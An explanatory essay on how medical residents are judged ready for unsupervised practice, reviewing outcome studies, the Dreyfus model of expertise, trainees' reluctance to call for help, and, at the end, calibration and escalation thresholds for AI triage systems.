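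The calculation also makes assumptions that training often breaks. Later cases have to resemble earlier ones, so a resident who has had the easy gallbladders can't count on the same success with the difficult ones. Someone has to notice the failures. And a clean record under supervision belongs to the resident and the attending together. If the attending twice stopped the resident from cutting the wrong duct, no patient came to harm, but a committee that wants to predict unsupervised work should count both as failures. One failure in 1,000 cases raises the upper limit from 0.3% to about 0.47%, and two raise it to about 0.63%. (The same arithmetic applies to the 250 and 1,000 reviewed cases in Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, and to robotaxis with miles in place of cases.)

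Supervisors can learn from a resident's habits as well as from the outcome of a case. An attending who sees a resident identify the bile duct from two angles before cutting learns something about how the resident will handle later gallbladder operations. An examiner can also ask about a disaster that the resident has never faced. Both methods can show how residents would handle events too rare for supervisors to observe often, but only if these habits and written answers predict patient outcomes.

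### Obstetricians' complications and where they trained

The strongest evidence that residency itself matters comes from a study of obstetricians, summarised in *Evaluating Residency Programs by Whether They Produce Good Doctors* (Asch, 2009). Asch and his colleagues collected hospital records of 4.9 million deliveries in Florida and New York between 1992 and 2007, performed by 4,124 obstetricians who had trained at 107 residency programmes. They calculated how often each programme's graduates had patients with major complications, such as heavy bleeding, infection or a serious tear. They adjusted for the women's health, insurance and background, for weekend admissions, and for the obstetrician's sex and years of experience.

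They then divided the programmes into fifths. Women whose obstetrician had trained in the worst fifth had a 13.6% risk of a major complication, compared with 10.3% in the best fifth. That is one extra complication for every 30 women. Sorting programmes by their results would produce some gap between top and bottom even if they differed only by luck. But luck wouldn't explain why programmes whose graduates had few complications of one type also tended to have few of the others.

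A more serious objection is that the best programmes attract the best students, who might have become good obstetricians anywhere. Asch and his colleagues tested this with scores from the national licensing examination, which doctors typically took around the start of residency. They had complete scores for 74% of the obstetricians. Adjusting for the scores left the ranking of programmes almost unchanged. Asch suggests that either the scores don't capture students' clinical ability, or what doctors learn in residency matters more for patients than what they learned in medical school.

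The study can't separate these two explanations. Programmes also choose residents by interview and reputation, and may pick people with steady hands or good judgement that a written examination would miss. Graduates of famous programmes may work in hospitals with better nurses and anaesthetists. Asch points out that a pregnant woman choosing a doctor needn't care whether the skill came from selection or training. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know what supervised practice adds.

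*A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* (van der Leeuw, Lombarts and colleagues, 2012) included 97 studies, and only Asch's traced patients' outcomes back to where their doctors had trained.

### Internists' examination scores and patient deaths

A result from a much larger group of doctors favours examinations. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who look after patients in hospital wards. It uses records of 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. The study compared doctors who worked in the same hospital, so differences in quality between hospitals should not have affected the results.

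The study used two measures from the end of each doctor's training, the score on the board's certification examination and a set of Milestone ratings, which every American residency must report to ACGME. At least twice a year, the programme's competency committee places each resident on a scale for each of roughly 22 skills (the number varies by specialty), grouped into six areas, including patient care, medical knowledge and professionalism.

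About 3.5% of patients died within seven days of admission. The rate was 8% lower for patients whose doctors had examination scores in the top quarter than for those whose doctors were in the bottom quarter, or roughly three fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. Readmissions within a week were 9.3% lower. By 30 days the relative difference in deaths had shrunk to 3.5%, but more patients had died by then, so the absolute difference was still about three per 1,000. High-scoring doctors also consulted other specialists slightly more often.

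The Milestone ratings predicted none of these outcomes. Patients of doctors with high overall ratings had a death rate 2.7% higher than patients of doctors with low ratings, a difference that chance could easily produce. The margin of error runs from 5.2% lower to 10.6% higher, so the study may have missed a modestly lower death rate among patients of highly rated doctors. The rating for medical knowledge, which written examinations also test, did not detectably predict the outcomes either.

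The results for licensing scores are similar. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) covers 150,907 patients in Pennsylvania with heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic lung disease. A patient's odds of dying in hospital were 6% lower when the doctor's score was one standard deviation above average, which is better than about 84% of colleagues. Some of the researchers were on the staff of the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps to run the examination. They reanalysed data from an earlier study that had found almost the same effect, so the two studies count as one piece of evidence.

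Asch and Abulela can both be right about licensing scores, because Abulela found them useful in predicting patient outcomes, while Asch tested whether they explained the gap between residency programmes. If scores affected complications in childbirth as much as they affected deaths in Pennsylvania, the average scores at the best and worst programmes would have to differ by about five standard deviations to account for the gap, which is almost the whole range from the weakest candidates to the strongest. Scores could therefore have a small effect on an individual doctor's results and still explain almost none of the difference between programmes.

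### Supervisors' ratings after residents graduate

Surgery might be a fairer test of supervisors' ratings, since an attending can watch a resident operate. Kendrick and colleagues (2023) compared the ratings that 701 general surgeons received in their last year of residency with the outcomes of 12,400 common, high-risk operations they performed on Medicare patients in their first two years of practice. Of the patients whose surgeons had been rated proficient, 23% had a complication, compared with 22% of the rest. In both groups, 9% had a severe complication and 5% died. Ratings of technical skill predicted these outcomes no better than ratings of professionalism or leadership.

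Smith, Yamazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings*, argue that this test was too crude because insurance claims record complications imprecisely, the general surgery ratings are vague about particular operations, and some programmes rate more generously than others. Their own study covers 327 young vascular surgeons and one operation, the repair of a bulging abdominal artery from the inside. They had experts choose the 15 of 31 ratings most relevant to the operation, and took the data on complications from a specialist registry.

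On the rating scale, 4 means ready for unsupervised practice. The table shows how much the odds of a major complication for a surgeon's patients changed with each extra point in the surgeon's rating, and how that change depended on the average rating the surgeon's training programme gave. An odds ratio of 1 means no change, and 0.5 means the odds halve.

| Programme's average rating | Odds ratio for each extra point | 95% confidence interval |
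|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 to 0.95 |
| 3.75 | 0.68 | 0.44 to 1.03 |
| 4.00 | 0.92 | 0.65 to 1.29 |
| 4.25 | 1.24 | 0.77 to 2.00 |

Only the first row shows a clear effect, and three-quarters of the programmes had averages of 3.77 or more. A full point is a large difference between two residents in the same programme, and a more typical third of a point would lower the odds by about a fifth. Smith and colleagues suggest that the stricter programmes were more wary of grade inflation and used the whole scale. Several of the researchers work for ACGME, which runs the rating system, and the team could match only 40% of the graduates to the registry. So this is limited evidence that ratings can predict complications in programmes willing to give low ratings.

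Surgeons who did more of these repairs also had slightly fewer major complications. That fits a learning curve, although better surgeons may also attract more patients.

Ratings do better at predicting what patients think of their doctors. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* (Chen, Mylod and colleagues, 2025) linked the ratings of 1,349 new doctors, mostly family doctors, to 87,885 patient surveys from their first year of practice. Among doctors whose programmes had rated their communication highly, 83.2% of patients gave the best possible overall score, compared with 79.7% for the other doctors. The gap was similar for ratings of professionalism. The study had survey data for only a small fraction of the 51,147 doctors who finished training in those years, but an earlier study that it cites also found that low ratings in the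 same two areas predicted more complaints from patients.

Examination scores can also predict complaints. Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues (2007) found that doctors with low communication scores on a Canadian national clinical skills examination later drew more complaints to medical regulators. Candidates in this examination interviewed and examined actors playing patients. In terms of Miller's pyramid, it tested whether they could show how to do the work, so it was closer to practice than a multiple-choice paper. The skills an assessment measures may matter more than whether it takes place in an examination hall or on a ward.

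### How training can work when the ratings do not

These results are easier to reconcile if we separate the effect of training from supervisors' ratings. Suppose residents at one hospital learn to control bleeding faster than residents at another. Each hospital's committee compares its residents with one another and with the expected standard for graduation, and gives most of them about 4 out of 5. Patients of the first hospital's graduates would have fewer complications, as in Asch's study, but the ratings would be almost the same at both hospitals, so they would predict very little.

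There is good evidence that committees use the scale differently. Average ratings in the vascular surgery programmes ranged from 2.99 to 4.97, and differences in skill alone are unlikely to explain that gap. Committees also seem to rate residents on a general impression. *Evaluating the Validity and Reliability of General Surgery Milestones 2.0* analysed ratings of 7,650 surgical residents and found that the ratings in all six areas mostly reflected one underlying judgement of overall competence. That would explain why Gray's knowledge rating worked so much worse than a knowledge test. In family medicine, licensing scores predicted later examination results but had no correlation with Milestone ratings, according to the review *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance*.

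The timing of ratings may make this worse. Programme directors may treat a 4 as a requirement for finishing, which gives them a reason to award it to everyone near graduation. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Wirtalla and colleagues (2024) that used ratings from the last two years of general surgery training. Some fourth-year ratings did predict deaths and serious complications among the surgeons' later patients. But the machine learning model used 120 features of the ratings and data from only 278 surgeons, so other researchers need to repeat the finding before anyone relies on it.

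A useful rating may fail to predict patient outcomes because a committee acted on it. If a committee finds that a resident ties poor knots and has her practise until she improves, her low rating will no longer predict bad results. Nobody has shown how often this happens, and ratings could also fail to correlate with outcomes under a lenient committee that never acts on them.

Studies that score surgical skill directly have found a connection with patients' results. Besides the videos of bile duct surgery, Smith and colleagues cite a study by Birkmeyer and colleagues that linked surgeons' technical skill to their complication rates. Watching a surgeon work can therefore help predict how that surgeon's future patients will do. With most Milestone ratings, that information seems to get lost between the operating room and the committee's form.

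These findings don't show that an examination could replace residency, because every doctor in Gray's study and every surgeon in Kendrick's had completed residency. Among these fully trained doctors, examination scores still predicted patient outcomes slightly, and ratings mostly didn't. Neither study included doctors with high scores but no supervised practice, because American boards don't license them.

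Hospitals hope that ratings of entrustable professional activities (EPAs) will predict patient outcomes better than Milestones do, because each rating records how much supervision a resident needs for one defined piece of work. There is no evidence of this yet. *Role of AI in Competency-Based Medical Education* describes the value of EPAs for predicting a trainee's professional future as still unclear, and Lazar and colleagues call for studies of outcomes before surgeons adopt EPAs fully. Those studies will need to pool the records of many hundreds of surgeons. The surgeons in Kendrick's study averaged about 18 of the relevant operations each, and about 5% of patients died, so a typical surgeon would have had one death or none, which is too few to distinguish skill from luck.

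## The Dreyfus account of expertise and its critics

Examination scores weakly predict patients' outcomes, and most supervisors' ratings don't predict them. Many educators nevertheless hold that a written test cannot measure what an expert does. Their best-known argument comes from two brothers at the University of California, Berkeley, Stuart Dreyfus, who worked in operations research (the mathematical study of decisions), and Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of artificial intelligence. In *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, a report for the US Air Force, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980) argued that learners start with abstract rules and come to rely on concrete experience instead.

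### Five stages of learning to land an aircraft

The brothers use a pilot as one example. The novice learns features that can be recognised without experience of flying, such as instrument readings or the angle of the horizon, and follows rules for moving the controls in response. After many real flights, the pilot becomes competent and recognises recurring patterns, such as being too high on the approach or close to a stall. An instructor cannot teach these patterns by listing features and has to point out good examples. The competent pilot has a guideline for correcting each problem but treats them all as equally important.

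A proficient pilot sees the whole situation in light of a goal. While landing, the pilot attends to the aircraft's height and its angle to the runway, and ignores the ground beyond the far end. That ground becomes relevant if the approach goes badly and the pilot considers climbing away for another attempt. The proficient pilot still chooses an action by applying a memorised principle.

Expert pilots have seen so many landings that each situation brings a response to mind without their having to apply a principle. Pilots at this stage report feeling that they are flying, whereas earlier they felt that they were operating an aeroplane. An expert who suddenly thinks about the controls flies worse. In mastery, the fifth stage, experts gain no new ability but have moments when they become so absorbed that they stop monitoring themselves and exceed even their usual standard.

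In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the Dreyfus brothers added an "advanced beginner" stage after the novice and made expertise the last stage. They kept their central claim that experts respond to situations they recognise rather than follow rules they could write down. *Diagnosing intuition* traces this claim to the philosophers' distinction between knowing that something is true and knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle. Skill that a person cannot put into words is often called tacit.

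Doctors describe their own work in similar terms. One physician in *Decision-making during obstetric emergencies* says that decisions come fast "'cause you just recognize the situation". But tacit skill can hide bad habits. In *Old habits die hard*, a Danish surgeon admits that he was not used to thinking about what moves a colonoscope through the bowel. His department had often turned the instrument more or less at random and given the patient more sedation.

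### The case against written tests

The brothers were writing about training, but their model also supports an argument against licensing people on the strength of a written test:

1. A written test describes a situation and rewards the answer that follows from a stated rule.
2. Novices and competent performers work in this way.
3. Experts respond to whole situations, and often cannot state a rule that would produce their response.
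4. A test can therefore certify the early stages of skill but not the later ones, which show only in real work.

The evidence for the third step is mostly people's descriptions of their own experience. The brothers drew on flight manuals, interviews with pilots, a jazz pianist's account of learning to improvise and a study of how chess players see the board. They distrusted laboratory experiments because people behave differently in them. They cited research in which judges setting bail followed the published guidelines in the laboratory but relied heavily on the recommendations of attorneys and probation officers in court. This is a good reason to doubt that a test shows normal behaviour, but it doesn't show that the judges decided better in court.

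They also cite an experiment in which 24 participants had to choose which envelopes to turn over to check the rule that every sealed letter has a fivepenny stamp. Twenty-two chose correctly, but only seven solved the same logic puzzle when it used arbitrary symbols. Familiar material clearly helped, but the participants may still have solved it by applying a rule.

Their most famous evidence is a demonstration in *Mind over Machine*. Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played games at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, so he can hardly have been calculating his moves in the ordinary way. But this was only one player, and because his opponent was weaker, Kaplan could have played worse than usual without losing the games. He could also have been using rules that had become automatic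 with practice, rather than recognition. In 1980 the brothers had conceded that no argument in principle excludes stored rules, but insisted that there was no experimental evidence for them.

The claim that tests reward only stated rules is weaker still. An experienced doctor may recognise the patient in a written case as quickly as one on the ward. *Implications of Cognitive Psychology for Measuring Job Performance*, which draws on work with Air Force technicians, recommends tests that also assess people's mental models and how they organise their knowledge. A licensing board admits beginners and doesn't need to certify expertise, so an examination that identifies competent beginners may be testing for the right stage.

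### From nursing to residency ratings

The model spread furthest in health care. Patricia Benner, an American nursing scholar, applied it to nurses in *From Novice to Expert* (1984). In *From Novice to Mastery-II* (2022), she still defends the model as the product of extensive research and rejects the belief that theory and technique generate all knowledge.

In medicine, Carraccio and colleagues proposed using the stages to track residents' progress, according to ICE Blog's *Education Theory Made Practical*. The Milestone scale has numbered levels of the same kind. *Skill progression models in emergency medicine training* reports that the Dreyfus model is the most cited theory in the teaching of emergency procedures, but gives no concrete guidance on how closely to supervise a learner at each stage. This is a serious gap for graduated autonomy, because a committee that rates a resident "proficient"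 still has to decide whether a supervisor should be in the room.

### Objections to the stages

The psychologists Fernand Gobet and Philippe Chassy object that nobody has shown that expertise develops in stages. Evidence for a stage would have to show that people's thinking changes fairly abruptly at about the same point in their development. Learners who gradually accumulated patterns in memory could give the same descriptions of becoming more intuitive, and Gobet and Chassy prefer this kind of gradual explanation. They also point out that chess experts do calculate, spending much of their time looking several moves ahead.

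A survey of Hungarian doctors and nurses, *Person- and job-specific factors of intuitive decision-making in clinical practice*, did find something like a jump in doctors' reliance on intuition, which was much higher among those with 16 to 20 years of experience than among those with 11 to 15. But the survey compared different doctors instead of following the same ones over time, and relying more on intuition doesn't mean having better intuition. The jump also comes long after most doctors have finished training.

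In a 2010 critique, the doctor Adolfo Peña accepts that the Dreyfus model may explain how people acquire some skills, but doubts that it explains clinical problem-solving, in which tacit and explicit knowledge constantly interact. For example, a doctor may recognise pneumonia at a glance and then work out the dose of antibiotic for a patient with failing kidneys. Norman (2005) gives an account of clinical reasoning that fits this interaction better. Practice on many examples makes concepts easier to apply to new problems and builds up a store of solved problems.

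The Dreyfus brothers accepted that experts deliberate. In *Mind over Machine* they treated looking ahead in chess as a special case, because a chess position is complete and objective, so an expert can grasp a future position as easily as the present one. In a later paper they added that experts deliberate when they have time, to improve their intuition rather than replace it. This answers the objection about calculation, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any careful thinking could count as improving an intuition. It also doesn't supply the missing evidence for stages.

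### When experience produces reliable intuition

Whether or not expertise develops in stages, a hospital needs to know when to trust an experienced person's judgement. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure without comparing options, while Daniel Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of intuition. They expected to disagree, but their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, set out two conditions for trusting intuition that they both accepted. The work must be regular enough to offer reliable cues to what will happen, and the person must have had long practice with rapid, unambiguous feedback. Confidence is not a good sign of accuracy, because people feel sure of mistaken intuitions too.

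Their best example of real skill is a group of nurses caring for newborn babies. The nurses could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not explain how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified the cues they were using. Some of these cues were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then used the cues to create a course for new nurses. So part of the nurses' tacit knowledge could be written down, which means an examiner could test it.

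Misleading feedback can produce confidence without skill. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often suspected that particular patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

Where the cues are weak, formulas often do better than experts. In a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, formulas were more accurate in 63, clinicians in 8, and neither in 65. *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge* (Luchins, 2012) describes pathologists who rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, from tissue samples. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had noted did predict survival. The formula still depended on pathologists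 to read the samples, but it weighed their observations more consistently than they did.

These conditions apply to supervisors as well as trainees. An attending who lets a resident start an operation finds out within the hour whether that was wise. A committee that approves a resident for independent practice is making a long-range prediction about a person, and its members seldom learn how the resident's patients fare years later. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and was confident he could tell who would do well, but his predictions proved almost worthless. A review that Kahneman and Klein cite lists personnel selection among the professions in which experienced people judge poorly. Lack of feedback may be one reason Milestone ratings mostly fail to predict patients' outcomes.

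### Doctors' performance after decades in practice

Experience with real cases does not seem to be enough to make doctors better. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care*, reviewed studies containing 62 evaluations of how doctors' performance varies with experience. In 32 of them, doctors with more years in practice did worse on every measure, and in another 13 they did worse on some. Performance showed straightforward improvement with experience in only two.

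The Dreyfus brothers could object to some of this evidence. All 12 evaluations that measured knowledge found a decline, but stated knowledge is what experts supposedly stop using. Many others measured whether doctors followed guidelines, which are also rules. Patient outcomes are the fairest test, but only seven studies measured them. The strongest of these covered 39,007 patients with heart attacks and found that mortality rose by 0.5% for each year since the doctor had graduated, with a margin of error that just includes no effect.

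Later research is more favorable to experience. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) covers studies published after that review. Of 63 evaluations, 27 found at least partly better care from more experienced doctors, 22 found no association and 14 found worse care. The clearest benefit was in safety, particularly in surgery. Heybati, Jacox and colleagues' *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (2026) similarly found that older surgeons' patients were generally less likely to die, although the differences were often small. In three studies of non-surgical care, younger doctors' patients seemed to do better.

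This pattern fits the conditions Kahneman and Klein set out. A surgeon sees bleeding at once, whereas a doctor who prescribes an outdated drug may never find out that a newer one would have saved the patient. There are other possible explanations. For instance, weak surgeons may stop operating earlier, so the older ones still working are the better ones. But years of practice are poor evidence of skill unless the person also got feedback that corrected their mistakes.

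### What AI diagnosis does to the argument

The Dreyfus brothers argued that no expert system could capture medical expertise. Engineers built these programs by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as rules. The brothers' prediction has held up rather well, because today's AI systems learn from vast numbers of examples and not from rules that specialists wrote.

The results are much harder to reconcile with the brothers' belief that expertise depends on a person's own involvement in real situations. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. In MAI-DxO, AI models act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, challenge one another and weigh the likely value of each test against its cost. The system and the human doctors worked through simulated cases by asking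 questions and ordering tests.

According to a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), Microsoft's diagnostic tool MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist doctors correctly diagnosed 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On emergency department cases, the tool scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

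So a system that has never treated a patient can diagnose patients more accurately than qualified doctors, at least when the patients are simulated, though it learned from text written largely by people who had treated patients. The study doesn't refute the brothers' account of how human experts think, but the system's design doesn't support it either. The system's panel lists possibilities and debates them openly, which is closer to Peña's mixture of tacit and explicit knowledge than to a pilot's wordless response.

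The comparison also favoured the system in one respect. 박 reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or a team would handle cases this difficult in a real hospital. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

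A simulated case is a more demanding test than a multiple-choice question, because the system has to decide what to ask. But someone has selected the problem in advance, as in any examination. Klein considers it a mark of real expertise to recognise when a situation fits no familiar pattern. A hospital can't tell from a score for correct diagnoses whether the system would notice such a case on a ward, or what it would do next.

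## Knowing one's limits and asking for help

An attending who goes home relies on the resident to call when something is wrong. Suppose two residents each see 100 patients on night shifts. The first manages 95 correctly but does not realise that the other five are beyond her. The second can manage only 90, but he recognises nine of the ten cases he can't manage and calls the attending. If the attending handles those nine correctly, the first resident's patients suffer five mistakes and the second's suffer one. The second resident will also make a few unnecessary calls, which most attendings would accept.

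A resident who knows less but recognizes when to call for help can be safer to leave unsupervised than a more knowledgeable resident who doesn't, as long as someone is available to take the call. This is why supervisors care so much about whether a trainee knows when to call when they decide whether to step back.

### What supervisors look for

In *Point-of-care Assessment of Medical Trainee Competence for Independent Clinical Work* (2008), Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues studied how supervisors judge whether trainees are ready to work independently. They observed 88 members of teaching teams in internal and emergency medicine for 216 hours and briefly interviewed 65 people, then held 36 longer interviews using video scenes to prompt discussion. Supervisors weighed four qualities in a trainee: knowledge and skill, discernment of limitations, truthfulness, and conscientiousness.

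A written examination is designed to test only the first of these. The other three determine whether the supervisor can rely on what the resident reports. An attending on the telephone needs to know that the resident would admit to not having listened to the patient's chest, and would go back at five o'clock to check the blood test. Supervisors judged such things partly by how trainees talked. They often have little other evidence, but a resident who presents cases fluently may sound more careful than he is.

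*The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision* (ten Cate and Chen, 2020) later drew five qualities from 13 publications on what supervisors look for. Its list largely matches the earlier one.

| Kennedy and colleagues | Ten Cate and Chen | What the quality covers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skill | Capability | Doing the task in varied circumstances, with a grasp of the whole situation |
| Discernment of limitations | Humility | Recognising one's limits, asking for help, accepting feedback |
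| Truthfulness | Integrity | Honesty, and putting the patient's interests first |
| Conscientiousness | Reliability | Consistent, predictable and responsible behaviour |
| (none) | Agency | Acting on a need without waiting for instructions |

Agency and humility can conflict. A resident who hears at 3 a.m. that a man has indigestion needs the agency to get up and see him, and then the humility to wake a senior doctor.

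Gin and colleagues regard humility as the quality that distinguishes trust in a trainee from trust in general. A supervisor can take over from a resident partway through a task, whereas someone who hands a parcel to a courier cannot. The resident therefore has a duty to say when the supervisor needs to take over.

These studies describe what supervisors value. They don't show that patients do better when supervisors choose residents this way, and most supervisors' ratings have not predicted patients' outcomes. But the argument for discernment doesn't depend only on supervisors' opinions, because indirect supervision cannot work if the trainee never calls for help.

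### Why trainees do not call

Trainees sometimes know they need help and still don't ask for it. Kennedy and colleagues (2009) studied why in *Preserving Professional Credibility*, using the same fieldwork from three teaching hospitals in a Canadian city. The 124 participants were 31 attendings, 57 residents, 28 medical students and eight nurses.

When deciding whether to ask for help, trainees considered how important the clinical question was and whether it fell within their role. They also considered whether the supervisor was available and approachable, their own skill, how much they wanted independence, and who was evaluating them. They believed that calling too often, or about the wrong things, would damage their credibility. To protect it, they made a case for why a request was important, saved questions for a good moment, worked out a plan before asking, and chose carefully whom to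 ask.

Requiring residents to propose a plan before calling is good practice, because they learn more than if they only ask what to do. Saving questions for later is riskier. A resident who holds three questions until the evening round interrupts the attending less often, but the patient the first question was about has to wait.

In a third paper from this fieldwork, *'It's a Cultural Expectation...'* (2009), Kennedy's group attributed the pressure to trainees' wish to belong to a profession of independent high achievers, and to heavy workloads and constant evaluation. One of their suggestions is to involve trainees when supervisors ask a colleague for help, so that trainees see independent doctors doing this too.

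Supervisors also discourage trainees from calling for help when they seem busy or complain about earlier calls, according to *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, a review of research on how trainees learn at work. This may apply only when the need for help isn't clear-cut, which is when a supervisor most needs to hear from the trainee.

British data suggest that hesitation to escalate a patient's care is common among trainee doctors. In 2025 the General Medical Council (GMC), the UK's medical regulator, asked about this for the first time in its annual survey, and 21% of trainees said they had hesitated at least once in the previous 12 months. The GMC's *National training survey 2025 results report* puts the figure at 29% in surgery, 27% in obstetrics and gynaecology and 26% in emergency medicine. The overall figure had not improved in the 2026 survey, which almost 52,000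 trainees answered.

A trainee who hesitates may still call, so these figures don't measure how often trainees failed to call. They also leave out trainees who never hesitated because they didn't realise anything was wrong.

The attending who takes a resident's call for help often helps decide how much autonomy the resident gets, which gives the resident a reason to call less. A resident who makes few calls in six months may be highly competent, may be hiding difficulties, or may not have noticed them. A committee can tell which only by looking at what happened to the patients the resident did not call about.

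### Rating oneself and noticing trouble

Asking doctors what they are bad at may not reveal their limits, because their ratings of themselves often don't match outside measures. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 studies that compared doctors' self-ratings with an examination, a simulation, a check of their charts or another outside measure. Of 20 comparisons, 13 found little or no relationship, or an inverse one, and seven found a positive one.

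In one of the studies, 62 American residents rated their ability to appraise a research article and then appraised one. The correlation between rating and score was 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In another, 50 Australian general practitioners rated how well they understood terms from evidence-based medicine and then explained them to an interviewer. Their explanations rarely matched their ratings and never exceeded them. Family doctors and internists more accurately judged their language skills and their work with patients from other cultures, since those who rated themselves highly tended to have more satisfied patients.

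Several of the studies found that the least skilled doctors and the most confident ones assessed themselves least accurately. In a 2023 review of the psychology of doctors' self-assessment, Fraundorf and colleagues explain that people with low skill might lack the knowledge to notice their own mistakes. A student who has learned the wrong rule for solving an equation will get the wrong answer and find nothing wrong when they check it with the same rule. Luck may also exaggerate the pattern, because someone who scores badly through bad luck will look overconfident even if their view of their own ability was sensible.

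Davis and colleagues acknowledge that the studies were of poor quality, and they didn't pool the results because the studies measured such different things. Fraundorf and colleagues interpret the medical evidence slightly more favorably, concluding that self-assessment predicts performance weakly to moderately. On either reading, a hospital shouldn't base decisions about who can work unsupervised on residents' ratings of their own ability.

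People are better, though, at noticing trouble in a particular case than at rating themselves in general. Rating themselves means averaging over hundreds of half-remembered cases, often without knowing how they turned out. A doctor on a night shift has to notice that a patient's case doesn't make sense, or that no answer comes to mind.

Eva and Regehr found in *Knowing when to look it up* (2007) that people took longer over questions they went on to answer wrongly, and could avoid questions they were likely to get wrong. Fraundorf and colleagues describe similar experiments in which people lost money for wrong answers but could decline to answer. When they later had to answer every question, they did much worse on the ones they had declined.

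In *Self-monitoring and its relationship to medical knowledge* (2012), McConnell, Regehr and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a national licensing examination for Canadian doctors. Candidates spent longer on questions they first answered wrongly, and were more likely to flag them for review and to change their answers. These differences were larger among candidates with high overall scores. Knowledge and discernment therefore tend to go together, so there may be few residents like the second one at the start of this section, who knows less than a colleague but recognises nine hard cases out of ten.

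McConnell and colleagues pointed out that nobody yet knew how this behaviour related to clinical work. An exam candidate only has to flag a question, whereas a resident has to phone someone. Fraundorf and colleagues report that people sometimes fail to seek help even when they have little confidence in their answer, perhaps because asking takes time and invites judgement.

Self-monitoring also has a weakness that particularly affects doctors. People judge whether they are right partly by how easily an answer comes to mind. Doctors often think of the right diagnosis within moments, so a wrong one that comes just as quickly may feel equally certain.

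### Surgeons who slow down

Experienced surgeons face this problem whenever an operation becomes routine. In *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room*, Moulton, Regehr and colleagues (2010) studied how surgeons move from working automatically to working with deliberate attention. They interviewed 28 surgeons and watched five liver, pancreas and bile duct surgeons perform 29 operations over 147 hours.

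The most obvious sign was that the surgeon stopped completely. The subtlest, called "fine-tuning", was that the surgeon kept operating while attending to some minor event. Failing to make the change at all was called "drifting", and it led to errors or near misses.

Surgeons could plan some of these moments in advance. *'Slowing down When You Should'* (2010), a companion paper by Moulton's group, gives the example of tying the blood vessels at the top of the thyroid gland, a step known to be delicate. An odd feature on a patient's scan can warn the surgeon beforehand. Other moments came as a surprise, such as finding a tumour stuck to the tissue around it. Surgeons thought that fatigue and confidence affected whether they slowed down.

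An examiner can test the planned moments of an operation by asking a candidate to list the dangerous steps. Unplanned moments are harder to test, and they can arise in operations that look easy. HealthLeaders, a trade publication, quotes a surgeon from the study who said that "bile duct injuries always happen in easy gall bladders". The surgeon and the team had been chatting.

This kind of evidence is biased because, as Moulton and colleagues acknowledge, an error is often the only sign that a surgeon was drifting. Nobody records the times when a surgeon's attention wandered and nothing went wrong, so the study cannot show how often drifting causes harm. But a supervisor in the room can watch whether a trainee stops talking when the anatomy looks wrong.

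### Calibration, abstention and escalation in AI systems

An AI system under indirect supervision also has to recognize the cases it should not handle. Engineers divide this problem into calibration, abstention and escalation. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its results, so that it is right in about 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%. Abstention means declining to answer, and escalation means handing the case to a human. A system that declines to answer a patient at midnight has abstained, but it has escalated the case only if a person receives it.

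An invented example shows how calibration can guide escalation. A clinic uses an AI system to decide which patient messages need a same-day appointment. Out of 1,000 messages, the system is 99% confident about 600, 95% confident about 200, 80% confident about 120 and 60% confident about 80. If it is perfectly calibrated, it will make 6, 10, 24 and 32 mistakes in these groups, or 72 in all. The clinic can set a confidence threshold and have a doctor decide every case below it.

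| Lowest confidence at which the system decides alone | Messages it handles | Messages sent to a doctor | Mistakes by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 1,000 | 0 | 72 |
| 80% | 920 | 80 | 40 |
| 95% | 800 | 200 | 16 |
| 99% | 600 | 400 | 6 |

Each step takes more messages to prevent a mistake than the last. Assuming the doctor is always right, the first 80 messages sent to the doctor prevent 32 mistakes, or one for every 2.5 messages. The next 120 prevent 24, or one for every five, and the last 200 prevent only 10, or one for every 20.

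The right threshold depends on how bad a mistake is compared with the cost of a doctor's time. Let *p* be the system's confidence, *h* the harm from a mistake and *c* the cost of a review. Escalation is worthwhile when the expected harm is greater than the cost:

(1 − *p*) × *h* > *c*

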